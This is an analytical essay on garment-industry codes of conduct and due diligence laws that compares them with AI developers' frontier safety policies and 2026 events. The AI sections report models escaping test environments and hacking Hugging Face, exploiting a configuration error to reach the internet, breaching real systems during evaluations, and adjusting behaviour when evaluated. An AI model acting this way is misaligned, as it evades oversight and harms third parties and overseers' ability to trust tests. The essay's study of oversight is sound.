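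Good advice may help a brand that doesn't realise how its late changes affect a factory. But Active already had a good reputation and took part in multistakeholder initiatives, and it still did not reward factories for improving when it placed orders. A guide is unlikely to change this unless the brand also judges its buyers by what happens in the factories.

Contracts could put more of the cost on the brand. In the ILO survey, only 45% of written contracts specified who would pay for changes to an order, and 35% of suppliers had at least one customer with no written contract. In the shirt example, a clause that moved the shipping date whenever the brand approved a sample late would have given the factory back its fourth week. However, a small factory that depends on one customer has little power to demand better terms. Suppliers could also cope better with small, urgent orders if they were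 more efficient, as the results of lean manufacturing at Nike's suppliers suggest.

Anner, Jennifer Bair and Jeremy Blasi have therefore argued for joint liability, under which a brand would share legal responsibility for violations at its suppliers. Anner also wants brands to calculate the full cost of making clothes decently, including adequate wages and safe buildings. His examples of shared responsibility include the Accord and the Fair Food Program, a worker-led scheme in American agriculture that he credits with adequate wages for thousands of farmworkers.

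The Accord's experience suggests that such terms would have to cover more than safety. Between 2011 and 2016, the prices European buyers paid factories fell by 9%, and the prices American buyers paid fell by 11%. Many of the American buyers had chosen the weaker Alliance. The Accord's financial clause covered only workplace safety and repairs, so a brand could lend a factory money for fire doors, pay it less for each shirt, and still comply.

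## From voluntary codes to legal duties

Making brands jointly liable, as Anner and his colleagues propose, would require a government willing to pass and enforce the law. Researchers disagree about whether corporate codes make this more or less likely. Those who hold the crowding-out view argue that codes and audits let companies claim they are handling the problem and give governments an excuse to inspect less. LeBaron and colleagues come close to this position when they link the growth of auditing to the retreat of public inspectors. Others think private and public regulation help each other, because auditors visit factories that inspectors rarely reach, and inspectors can punish violations that auditors can only record.

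### Codes in strong and weak states

If codes and governments do help each other, codes should work better in countries with stronger laws and freer societies. Nike's suppliers scored higher where the rule of law was stronger, but that evidence comes from one company. *Codes in Context* (Toffel, Short and Ouellet, 2014) used more than 44,000 audits that one auditing firm carried out at 21,836 factories in 47 countries between 2004 and 2009.

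The average audit found 6.4 violations. Among the tested features of the factory's own country, press freedom had the strongest association with violations. An increase of one standard deviation in press freedom was associated with 1.7 fewer violations, or 27%, compared with 0.4 fewer for the same increase in legal protection for unions and bargaining. The audit counts excluded union rights, so countries that protected unions had fewer violations of other kinds, such as those on hours and safety. Countries that had ratified more international labour conventions also had slightly fewer violations, though this result was statistically weak. The number of international campaign groups in a country made no detectable difference.

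Factories whose buyers came from countries with more public-spirited citizens had about one fewer violation, but this result is less convincing. American buyers accounted for 81% of the audits and German buyers for most of the rest, so the comparison is largely among a handful of countries. The survey questions used to measure public-spiritedness were mostly about the environment.

Differences between countries also accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in violations, so good government evidently doesn't guarantee good factory conditions. Forged records may hide some of the difference between countries, though, since Kuruvilla found unreliable audits especially common in China, where the press is not free.

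In *Production goes global, compliance stays local*, Distelhorst, Locke and colleagues compared Hewlett-Packard's latest audits of 137 electronics supplier factories, each of which the company had audited at least twice. Factories in China complied with 54% of the labour items, those in other developing countries with 84%, and those in high-income countries with 94%. The gap between China and the other developing countries hardly changed when the researchers allowed for how often Hewlett-Packard had audited a factory, how much it bought there and whether its managers had been trained, none of which clearly predicted compliance.

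China and the other developing countries scored similarly on the quality of their bureaucracies and courts, but differed much more in whether people could organise. In Guadalajara, Mexico, electronics employers worked with a local labour group, CEREAL, to settle workers' complaints. It handled over 4,000 claims, usually in one to three months, while the courts took one to three years. By 2009 none of Hewlett-Packard's Mexican suppliers was breaking its rules on agency workers.

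At a Chinese supplier that the study calls Gamma, auditors noted in 2007 that there was no union, so the factory set up a branch of the official union, chaired by a human resources manager. A year later, only three of the 16 workers auditors interviewed had heard of the branch, and the factory was underpaying overtime. Managers elsewhere in China said local officials had promised not to enforce the monthly overtime limit until a factory reached nearly three times that limit.

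China is the only country in its group, so something else about Chinese factories could explain part of the gap. The Mexican case is still good evidence that a code can work better when workers have an ally outside the factory. But neither study settles the dispute about crowding out. Codes could work best in countries with strong governments and still weaken those governments over time. To test that, researchers would have to track public inspection before and after companies adopted codes.

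### Five laws

Since 2017, several governments have turned parts of the codes into law. Due diligence laws require a company to look for abuses in its supply chain and act on what it finds. The American and Californian laws in the table work differently.

| Law | Who is covered | What they must do | Who can enforce it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, duty of vigilance (2017) | French companies with 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide, including subsidiaries | Publish and carry out a plan to identify and prevent serious abuses, including at regular suppliers | Anyone with a legal interest, such as a union, through the courts | Court orders backed by penalty payments; damages to victims |
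| Germany, supply chain act (in force 2023) | Companies with 3,000 employees in Germany, or 1,000 from 2024 | Analyse risks, prevent and correct violations, take complaints, report yearly | A federal agency, BAFA | Fines of up to €8 million, or 2% of turnover for large companies; exclusion from public contracts |
| US, Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act (in force 2022) | Importers of any size | Show that goods have no link to Xinjiang or a listed company, or prove that no forced labour went into them | US customs | Loss of the shipment |
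| California, Garment Worker Protection Act (in force 2022) | Anyone who has clothes made in California, including brands | Guarantee sewing workers' wages; piece rates are banned without a union contract | Workers, through the state Labor Commissioner | Unpaid wages and damages; $200 per worker per pay period for piece rates |
| EU due diligence directive (2024, as adopted) | EU companies with over 1,000 employees and €450 million turnover; foreign companies with that turnover in the EU | Identify, prevent and remedy abuses in the supply chain; adopt a climate plan | National authorities, and victims through the courts | Fines with a maximum of at least 5% of turnover; damages |

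No regulator enforces the French law. The original bill included fines of up to €10 million, but the Constitutional Council struck them out because the duties were too vague to punish with fines. A victim can claim damages but must prove that a proper plan would have prevented the harm, which is difficult when the company holds most of the documents.

Germany's supply chain act instead gave an agency power to investigate and fine companies, but created no new right to damages. Its duties mainly cover a company's own operations and direct suppliers. A brand has to look further down the chain only when it has solid indications of a violation, so it could miss the unapproved workshops that take on rushed orders. But purchasing practices are among the things a company must change to reduce the risks it finds.

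The American law puts the burden of proof on the importer. Customs presumes that anything made wholly or partly in Xinjiang, the region that grows most of China's cotton, involved forced labour. To rebut this presumption, an importer needs "clear and convincing evidence." An ordinary social audit is unlikely to provide it, because a worker in Xinjiang cannot safely tell an auditor that she is there against her will. In practice, an importer is better off buying its cotton elsewhere. The EU adopted a forced labour ban in 2024, which applies from December 2027, but its authorities will have to prove the forced labour themselves.

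California's law comes closest to the joint liability that Anner wants. Suppose a Los Angeles contractor pays 30 workers $6 an hour for a 40-hour week when the minimum wage is $15. It owes them $10,800 in unpaid wages for each week. If it closes, they can claim the money from the brand whose clothes they sewed, without the help of a student campaign. But the law covers only work done in California, and most clothes sold there are made elsewhere.

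### What the EU removed

The EU directive was the most ambitious of these laws, and governments began to weaken it before any company had to comply. A 2025 measure, which lawyers called "stop-the-clock," only delayed it, as A&O Shearman's *Omnibus I Directive Published In OJ* explains. *Directive (EU) 2026/470* then rewrote much of it. The new directive entered into force on 18 March 2026, according to DLA Piper's *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive*.

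| | As adopted in 2024 | After the 2026 changes |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | Over 1,000 employees and €450 million turnover | Over 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion turnover |
| Civil liability | A common rule for the whole EU | Left to national law |
| Lawsuits by unions and NGOs for victims | Every country must allow them | Each country decides |
| Maximum fine | At least 5% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover |
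| Last resort with a supplier | End the relationship | Suspend it |
| Routine review of the company's measures | Every year | Every five years |
| Climate plan | Required | Not required |
| Deadline for national laws | July 2026 | July 2028 |
| Companies must comply | In stages, July 2027 to July 2029 | July 2029 |

The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that the new thresholds cut the number of companies covered by 70%. It cites a count by SOMO, a Dutch research group, which found that 2,907 companies in 1,447 corporate groups are still covered. The EU reasoned that the largest companies have the most influence over their suppliers and can best afford the work. That is true of companies considered individually, but a supplier may sell to ten medium-sized brands and none of the largest.

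The change to civil liability may matter more. The survivors of the Ali Enterprises fire lost their case against KiK because a German court applied Pakistan's time limit. The 2024 directive would have required European courts to apply their own country's liability rules in such cases and given victims at least five years to sue. The 2026 text no longer requires courts to put those rules ahead of foreign law. Countries may still choose to require this, and victims must receive full compensation if national law makes a company liable. But a worker's chances of winning will now depend on which country the brand comes from.

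Replacing termination with suspension is easier to defend. A company does not have to suspend a supplier if doing so would clearly cause more harm than the abuse, and it can keep buying while a correction plan has a reasonable chance of success. Campaigners had long wanted brands to stay and fix problems, though Gap's experience with failing suppliers suggests that a weaker threat also has a drawback.

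The amended directive also limits what individual countries can add. They may set stricter rules on liability or for specific products, but not their own general due diligence rules for an entire sector such as clothing. The European Commission must report by July 2031 on whether to bring back the old thresholds or cover more companies in high-risk industries.

### Germany's retreat

At the same time, the German government moved to relax its own act. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Plenum berät über Vorlagen zum Lieferkettengesetz* (2026) describes a government bill, first read on 16 January 2026, that would abolish the yearly reports and punish only serious breaches but keep the due diligence duties. According to Deutschlandfunk's *Bundestagsdebatte* (2026), a Left Party member said in the debate that the bill would make the act a toothless tiger, while a junior labour minister defended it as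 a simplification for business. The far-right AfD wanted to abolish the act, arguing that such rules close factories and put workers in poor countries out of work.

The larger cut is due when Germany applies the EU directive. On 2 July 2026 the governing parties announced that they would adopt it without additions, though this still needs legislation. Van Rinsum (2026) reports in *Reformpaket der Koalition* that the plan would leave about 150 German companies covered. Haufe's *Änderungen an der CSDDD durch das Omnibus-Paket* cites the charity Misereor's estimate of 120, down from 2,700.

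Campaigners have commissioned a legal opinion on the plan, because a clause in the directive prohibits using it to lower existing protection. But the preamble to the 2026 text says countries may adjust older due diligence laws to match the directive, "in particular their scope." This wording seems aimed at laws like Germany's, though a preamble is not itself binding.

Enforcement has apparently weakened already. ZDFheute's *Lieferkettengesetz unter Druck* concluded that the economics ministry under Katherina Reiche was systematically weakening BAFA's checks. *Pflichten für Unternehmen* (van Rinsum, August 2026) also reported staff shortages and instructions from above. A law that relies on one agency is vulnerable to this, whereas French unions and NGOs can go to court whether or not the government approves.

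As of October 2026, the German act is still in force but due to be cut back, and the EU directive is law but binds no company until 2029. The French, American and Californian laws remain in force. France must bring its law into line with the directive by July 2028.

### More of the same audits?

Critics who side with the campaigners worry that companies will comply with due diligence laws by buying more audits. The laws mostly regulate what a company does rather than what happens to workers. The European Union acknowledges in the 2026 preamble that a company could miss an abuse and still have met all its obligations. It also lets companies get information from industry and multistakeholder initiatives, whose auditors have often missed violations of union rights. A brand could map its risks, send every supplier a new code, commission the usual audits and document all of this for the regulator.

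Under the directive, using an outside auditor does not protect a company from liability, but this safeguard is much weaker now that countries can decide whether to impose liability at all. The directive also requires companies to change their own purchasing practices where necessary, a duty that the 2026 amendments kept. This duty could address a cause of violations that audits rarely record, but only if regulators ask to see prices and delivery dates as well as audit reports.

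The first French ruling on the merits gives the critics some support. In December 2023, after a union complained about undocumented workers at subcontractors of La Poste, the postal company, a Paris court found the company's vigilance plan inadequate. It ordered La Poste to map its risks more precisely, assess subcontractors on that basis and consult unions on its complaints procedure. It refused to order particular protective measures, leaving those to the company, and imposed no penalty payments. The Paris appeal court upheld the judgment in June 2025. A better risk map could help workers, but the union had to sue for one, and the first judgment came more than six years after the law passed.

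American court cases have so far mainly concerned the government's list of companies. In February 2024 the Court of International Trade refused to suspend the listing of Ninestar, a Chinese printer maker, while its lawsuit continued. The import ban applies without workers having to sue, but it doesn't compensate them. Customs can count the shipments it stops, but independent researchers cannot go to Xinjiang to find out whether forced labour has declined.

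There is little evidence yet on whether the due diligence laws have improved factory conditions. The German act reached its full scope only in 2024. A study could compare suppliers of companies just above and just below a legal threshold, much as Amengual and Distelhorst did with Gap's pass mark. But many factories sell to both kinds of company, which would make any effect harder to detect.

Early evidence from California is rather discouraging. The U.S. Department of Labor's 2022 survey of the Southern California garment industry found federal wage violations in 80% of its investigations, and one contractor paid as little as $1.58 an hour. About a third of contractors still paid by the piece, which the state had banned that January. The survey came too soon to show the law's lasting effect and did not measure how many workers later recovered wages from brands. But over half the employers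 had kept some or all wages off the books, so government inspectors faced the same false payrolls as the brands' auditors.

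## AI developers' self-written safety policies, 2023–2026

About 25 years passed between clothing companies' first codes of conduct and France's due diligence law. AI developers published their first safety policies in 2023, and California passed a law requiring them about two years later.

In a frontier safety policy, an AI developer states which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. "Frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day. Anthropic's policy is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework.

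### Thresholds, tests and safeguards

Most policies rely on an if-then rule. The developer picks a danger, such as cyberattacks, and decides how capable a model would have to be to make that danger seriously worse. It then tests its models against that threshold. If a model crosses it, the developer must have certain safeguards in place before going further, and some policies commit the developer to stop if it can't put them in place.

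According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model rated High could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model rated Critical could open up entirely new routes, and OpenAI also needs safeguards during its development. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that a model is rated Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in secure systems by itself, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance.

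The company also decides whether a model has passed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. An internal advisory group "may" review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

Rost (2026) notes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour. A company's test results may therefore be misleading even if it publishes them in full.

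### From the White House to Seoul

AI developers wrote these policies while also making promises to governments. In July 2023 the Biden administration persuaded seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, to sign eight voluntary commitments. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, report on what the models could do, and protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy of the model.

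The July text applied only to models more powerful than any released at the time. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the White House also created no mechanism for monitoring the companies.

Anthropic published its first safety policy in September 2023, OpenAI in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that month, companies promised governments that they would publish such policies and that, in extreme cases, they would not develop a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. By 2025, twelve companies had published policies, each setting its own thresholds.

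### Scores for disclosure and scores for wording

Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Across the three questions on this, the 16 companies together earned about 8 of 48 possible points, and 11 companies earned none. Some of those 11 hardly develop models, and a company with good security has a reason not to describe it in public. Wang and colleagues gave a zero when they found no public evidence, so a zero doesn't show that a company broke a promise. They gave a point when a company had published something suitable, whether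 or not anyone had checked that it was true.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the wording of the twelve published policies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They work at SaferAI, a group that evaluates AI companies' risk management. Anthropic's policy scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

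These low scores partly reflect the choice of standard. SaferAI had helped to devise the risk management framework behind the criteria, and Stelling and colleagues accept that a young industry may score low compared with industries that have decades of practice. Their "peer ceiling" is harder for companies to dismiss, because it is based on commitments that competitors have already made. A company that copied the best existing policy on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

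The gap was widest on governance, where the ceiling was 75% and the median 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. All twelve scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, because they used words such as "severe" without defining them in measurable terms. Most also avoided committing to major steps such as pausing development by using phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate," which make a broken promise almost impossible to detect.

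Neither study measured what a company does when it has a dangerous model nearly ready and a competitor is about to release one. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company's written commitments may not reflect its practice. A careless company with a good drafter could have a less vague policy than a cautious company. Much better evidence of how companies behave became available in 2026.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

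Anthropic's policy scored best, and earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if the company's safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped the pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* summarises Anthropic's argument that the world ends up less safe if one developer stops while its rivals race ahead.

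This could well be true, particularly if the rivals are more reckless. But Anthropic had competitors when it made the pledge, and any company could use the same argument to justify carrying on. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that companies that judge their risks relative to competitors could all weaken their standards together.

The new policy relies more on published goals and regular risk reports. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes one such goal, set in February 2026 with a deadline of January 2027. Anthropic would develop an internal method of finding ways past its filters against chemical and biological weapons, and the method had to do at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. On 6 October, Anthropic declared that it had met the goal. The goal is far more specific than most of the promises SaferAI scored, although Anthropic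 assessed its own success. Unlike the old pledge, a research goal does not limit which models the company can build.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists changes since the previous report to two thresholds, those for automating AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Thresholds do not bind a company tightly if it can move them as its models approach them. Listing the changes does at least let outsiders see them, which Stelling and colleagues had found difficult with some earlier revisions.

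Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, included the rewrite in a long list of complaints. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied by listing decisions that had cost the company money, such as delaying its Mythos model, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* by the blogger thezvi. thezvi agreed that the costs were substantial but thought Anthropic had little choice in several cases.

### Who paused in 2026, and why

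In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing in an isolated environment escaped to the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. A rule requiring safeguards before deployment could not have prevented the attack by itself, because the attack happened during testing.

A few weeks later OpenAI assessed a different model, Astra, and concluded that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability. It paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI gave its written policy as the reason, and the policy worked roughly as designed, because a test result near the threshold led to tighter controls before release. But OpenAI made this judgement soon after its other models had carried out a real attack, and it might have read the same results less cautiously if that attack had not happened.

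OpenAI went further in mid-August, pausing some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks and keeping its largest planned run on hold. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* attributes the new safety measures to both Astra's test results and the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI insisted that the measures were part of a wider tightening and not solely a response to the breach. It was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework, much of which dated from 2023.

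The next pause came after a research model in training exploited a configuration error on 20 September to get limited internet access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

OpenAI also held back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, saying it needed more time to meet its own safety standards, some of which seem to have been new. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, the company argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing a frontier training run, and said it was still working on a framework for this.

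Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on 19 August that Anthropic thought its guardrails made a pause like OpenAI's unnecessary. By the end of the month, however, Anthropic had found that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations, and had announced that it was pausing some of its riskier training for several weeks. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic later delayed the initial training of new models by six weeks and said the decision was independent of any safety incident.

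Neither company cited outside pressure as its reason in these accounts, but companies would be expected to leave it out even if it had played a part. The pauses still show that developers will sometimes slow down voluntarily. OpenAI says that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and it acted without knowing whether other developers were applying similar standards. Anthropic delayed its training when it no longer had a pledge that required it to. But the announced pauses lasted only weeks, and several followed incidents that the existing policies had failed to prevent.

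### Evaluators inside the companies

In September Amodei proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do this too. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which they pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

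Outside reviewers had previously depended on what a company chose to send them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists some of the non-public evidence METR used, including five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

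Since October, six METR employees have worked with Anthropic's hardware and office space. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describe the terms. Apollo Research, another evaluator, reached an agreement with OpenAI in November. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) and thezvi's post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describe the terms of that agreement.

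| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's risk assessment staff, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Talking to employees | Anthropic encourages staff to treat METR like colleagues | Pre-approved employees; OpenAI must be told before substantive talks with others |
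| Publishing | No company veto | Two reports; to publish what employees say, Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence |
| Redactions | Narrow categories, which METR can dispute in public | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo can explain the effect |

OpenAI's terms fall short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back." OpenAI replied that there were no standards for embedded evaluation yet, that evaluators could ask to speak to other staff, and that it expected to deepen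 the arrangements.

Even so, Apollo's task is useful because it addresses questions that an outsider could not answer by reading the Preparedness Framework. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this.

Anthropic's better terms apply only to METR so far. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report, needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. But both companies still choose their own evaluators, and in voluntary arrangements they can decide whom to invite back.

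### State laws, the EU and California's lawsuit

California's SB 53 law requires large frontier developers to publish their safety policies, including how they manage risks from models used only inside the company. A developer that violates its own policy can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still unclear. The fine is also very small for these companies. California attracted $366 billion in AI venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

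Punishing companies for breaking their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less. One of Calvin's complaints was that Anthropic had written a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, with no binding provisions on models used internally. If he is right, the document written to comply with the law does not cover internal use, which is when the 2026 incidents happened.

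New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require audits starting in 2028. Auditors could determine whether a company follows its policy if they get enough access. In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires them to give their policies to the AI Office. The EU has had enforcement powers since August 2026.

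The first big legal test may come from much older laws. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he sued for public nuisance and under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which Marc Kasky had used against Nike in 1998. Bonta claims that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and made deceptive promises about safety.

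Bonk (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* that the state wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. The state also wants a judge to order changes to the company's practices and make it give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). These demands could cost OpenAI much more than the penalties. OpenAI answered that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI developer had identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since the attack. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

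Both companies have since asked for common rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation covering risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, along with limits on the pace of AI development and on AI systems that build their successors, but he considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable. thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also opposes broad federal preemption of state laws, although an earlier draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress would have overridden significant parts of them.

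Hours after Amodei's proposals appeared, OpenAI suggested shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate before a model crossed each limit, but OpenAI did not say who would enforce this. It wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that perplexity figures are hard to compare between developers, and that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published ones because they come from its internal code.

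## Which lessons carry over from clothing codes to AI safety policies

A sceptic could use the history of clothing codes to argue that AI safety policies won't achieve much:

1. Clothing codes changed little because the company wrote the rules, chose or paid the inspectors, faced no penalty when suppliers broke the rules, and often saved money when they did.
2. AI safety policies share these four features.
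3. AI safety policies will therefore change little.

Teerakowitkajorn (2025), in *AI Labor in Asia*, makes a similar argument about workers in AI supply chains, comparing talk of "ethical" AI to the voluntary codes that corporations used to avoid real change. Nobody has tested the argument on frontier safety policies, which are only about three years old, so any conclusion about them is an inference from what happened with clothing codes.

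### How well the four features match

Pay rose in the Indonesian factories that campaigners targeted, and Bangladeshi factories fixed most of the hazards that engineers found, so the claim that codes changed little is too strong. But these exceptions fit the sceptic's explanation quite well, because in each case one of the four features was missing. The Indonesian government, not Nike, set the minimum wage, and the Bangladesh Accord let unions take a brand to arbitration. Gap kept its own code and auditors, but its failing factories improved only after it threatened to cancel their orders. The lack of a penalty may therefore be the most important of the four features, though Gap is only one company.

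AI developers write their own policies, and they still choose most of their evaluators. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on auditing AI systems made of several components, found that most of the audits had no external, independent auditor. Over 66% of the audits were concepts or proposals, so the review is better evidence of what researchers are planning than of what companies do.

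*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers take part in evaluations voluntarily and have a lot of control over the terms. Evaluators need a developer's goodwill to see its next model, which gives them a reason to soften their criticism. Several co-authors work for evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, so they know this pressure first-hand, though their organisations would also benefit from more auditing.

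AI developers are more exposed to penalties than they were in 2023. California can now fine a developer that violates its own policy. The state also sued OpenAI about three years after the company published its first policy, while Marc Kasky sued Nike six years after Nike adopted its code.

Clothing brands and AI developers have only partly similar commercial motives for preventing harm. A brand could ignore injuries at a supplier until a campaigner publicised them, but an AI developer has a direct commercial reason to stop its own model from attacking people. Brundage and colleagues give the example of aviation, where companies have a strong interest in safety because far fewer people would fly if it were dangerous. But harm from an AI model may be harder to trace than a plane crash, and it may fall on people who never chose to use the model.

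### Where AI developers differ from clothing brands

Clothing brands wrote codes of conduct for their suppliers, while AI developers write safety policies for themselves. This should make an AI policy easier to follow, because OpenAI can tell its own staff to stop a training run, whereas Nike had to change the behaviour of hundreds of factory owners and often didn't know what they were doing. But it also means that no separate company enforces the policy. Gap could withdraw its orders from a factory that broke its code, while an AI developer would have to penalise itself for breaking its own policy.

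Compliance with AI safety policies is also harder to check than compliance with clothing codes. An inspector can see whether a fire door is locked, but judging whether a model has crossed a capability threshold depends on which tests the developer ran and how hard it tried to make the model succeed. Brundage and colleagues note that outsiders seldom verify developers' safety claims, partly because few are specific enough. The Fair Labor Association's auditors had a similar problem with freedom of association, where they had to rely on their own judgment and usually missed violations. Audits can fail even when hazards are visible, as when auditors certified Ali Enterprises despite its barred windows.

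Factory violations recur, so researchers could compare thousands of audits, but there is no such record for the most serious AI harms. Suppose a developer releases ten models without a catastrophe. If each release carried a 25% risk, the developer would still have about a 6% chance of getting through all ten safely, so ten safe releases could not rule out a risk that high. Researchers can count smaller incidents, and Brundage and colleagues recommend treating near misses as early warnings. The breaches of 2026 are useful evidence, but nobody knows how many such breaches to expect for each catastrophe.

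The small number of frontier AI developers makes monitoring easier. The Fair Labor Association inspected about 3% of its members' factories a year, while evaluators could realistically work inside every frontier developer. But an evaluator that falls out with one developer loses a large part of its potential work, and a dissatisfied customer has few alternatives.

The comparison is less favourable to AI policies when it includes what companies give up to comply. Nike made no promise about wages in 1998, though higher factory pay would have added little to the price of a shoe, while an AI developer that paused could lose its lead over its rivals. If AI developers, like the brands, give in mainly on demands that require little sacrifice, they will keep their promises to test models and publish reports but abandon promises to pause. Anthropic's withdrawal of its pledge to pause fits this prediction,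 but the pauses of 2026 do not.

A joint promise would reduce the disadvantage of acting alone, as it did for the Accord's members. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors could check whether rivals were keeping such a promise without the companies having to open their records to each other. Competition law might be an obstacle, as it was for clothing companies.

Finally, the Accord had unions to sign and enforce it. But a frontier model might put almost anyone at risk, and those people have no organisation that could sign a contract with a developer for them.

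A developer that wants to follow its policy is in a much better position to do so than Nike was. But if a developer doesn't want to, outsiders will probably find it harder to detect violations and force a change than they did with clothing brands. The sceptic's conclusion is therefore too general, though it may well be right about the promises that cost the most to keep.

### Data labellers

The comparison with clothing applies much more directly to the people who label training data for AI models. According to Thomson Reuters, some are employees of the big AI developers and others work for outsourcing companies. Many are independent contractors who bid for tasks on online platforms and are paid by the piece.

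AI companies' supplier codes also look similar to those of clothing brands. OpenAI's *Supplier Code of Conduct* sets minimum standards for suppliers, staffing agencies and their subcontractors. Scale AI, whose workers label data for other companies, has a *Business Partners Code of Conduct* that requires firms below it in the supply chain to provide safe conditions and treat workers with dignity. A labeller could therefore come under both codes without working directly for either company.

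SOMO has collected reports of conditions like those Jeff Ballinger documented. In 2025, workers in the Philippines who labelled data for Google's self-driving car division through Scale AI reported earning less than the legal minimum wage. That September, American media reported that GlobalLogic workers improving Google's Gemini models had lost their jobs after complaining about pay and conditions. In January 2026, workers at Covalen in Dublin, whose services for Meta include AI training, went on strike.

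Wider assessments are also discouraging. Fairwork, a research network backed by the University of Oxford and the WZB research centre in Berlin, assessed 16 online work platforms on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation in its *Cloudwork Ratings 2025* (2025). Most failed to meet even basic standards, according to Workplace Insight's *Online gig economy is failing to meet even the most basic labour*. In its report on the labelling company Sama, Fairwork (2025) argues that speed, scale and low cost take priority where no binding rules exist. But Fairwork's *AI Supply Chain Assessment* (2025) of Appen, a similar company, lists changes that Appen has made, so companies may respond to an outside assessment even if no law requires it.

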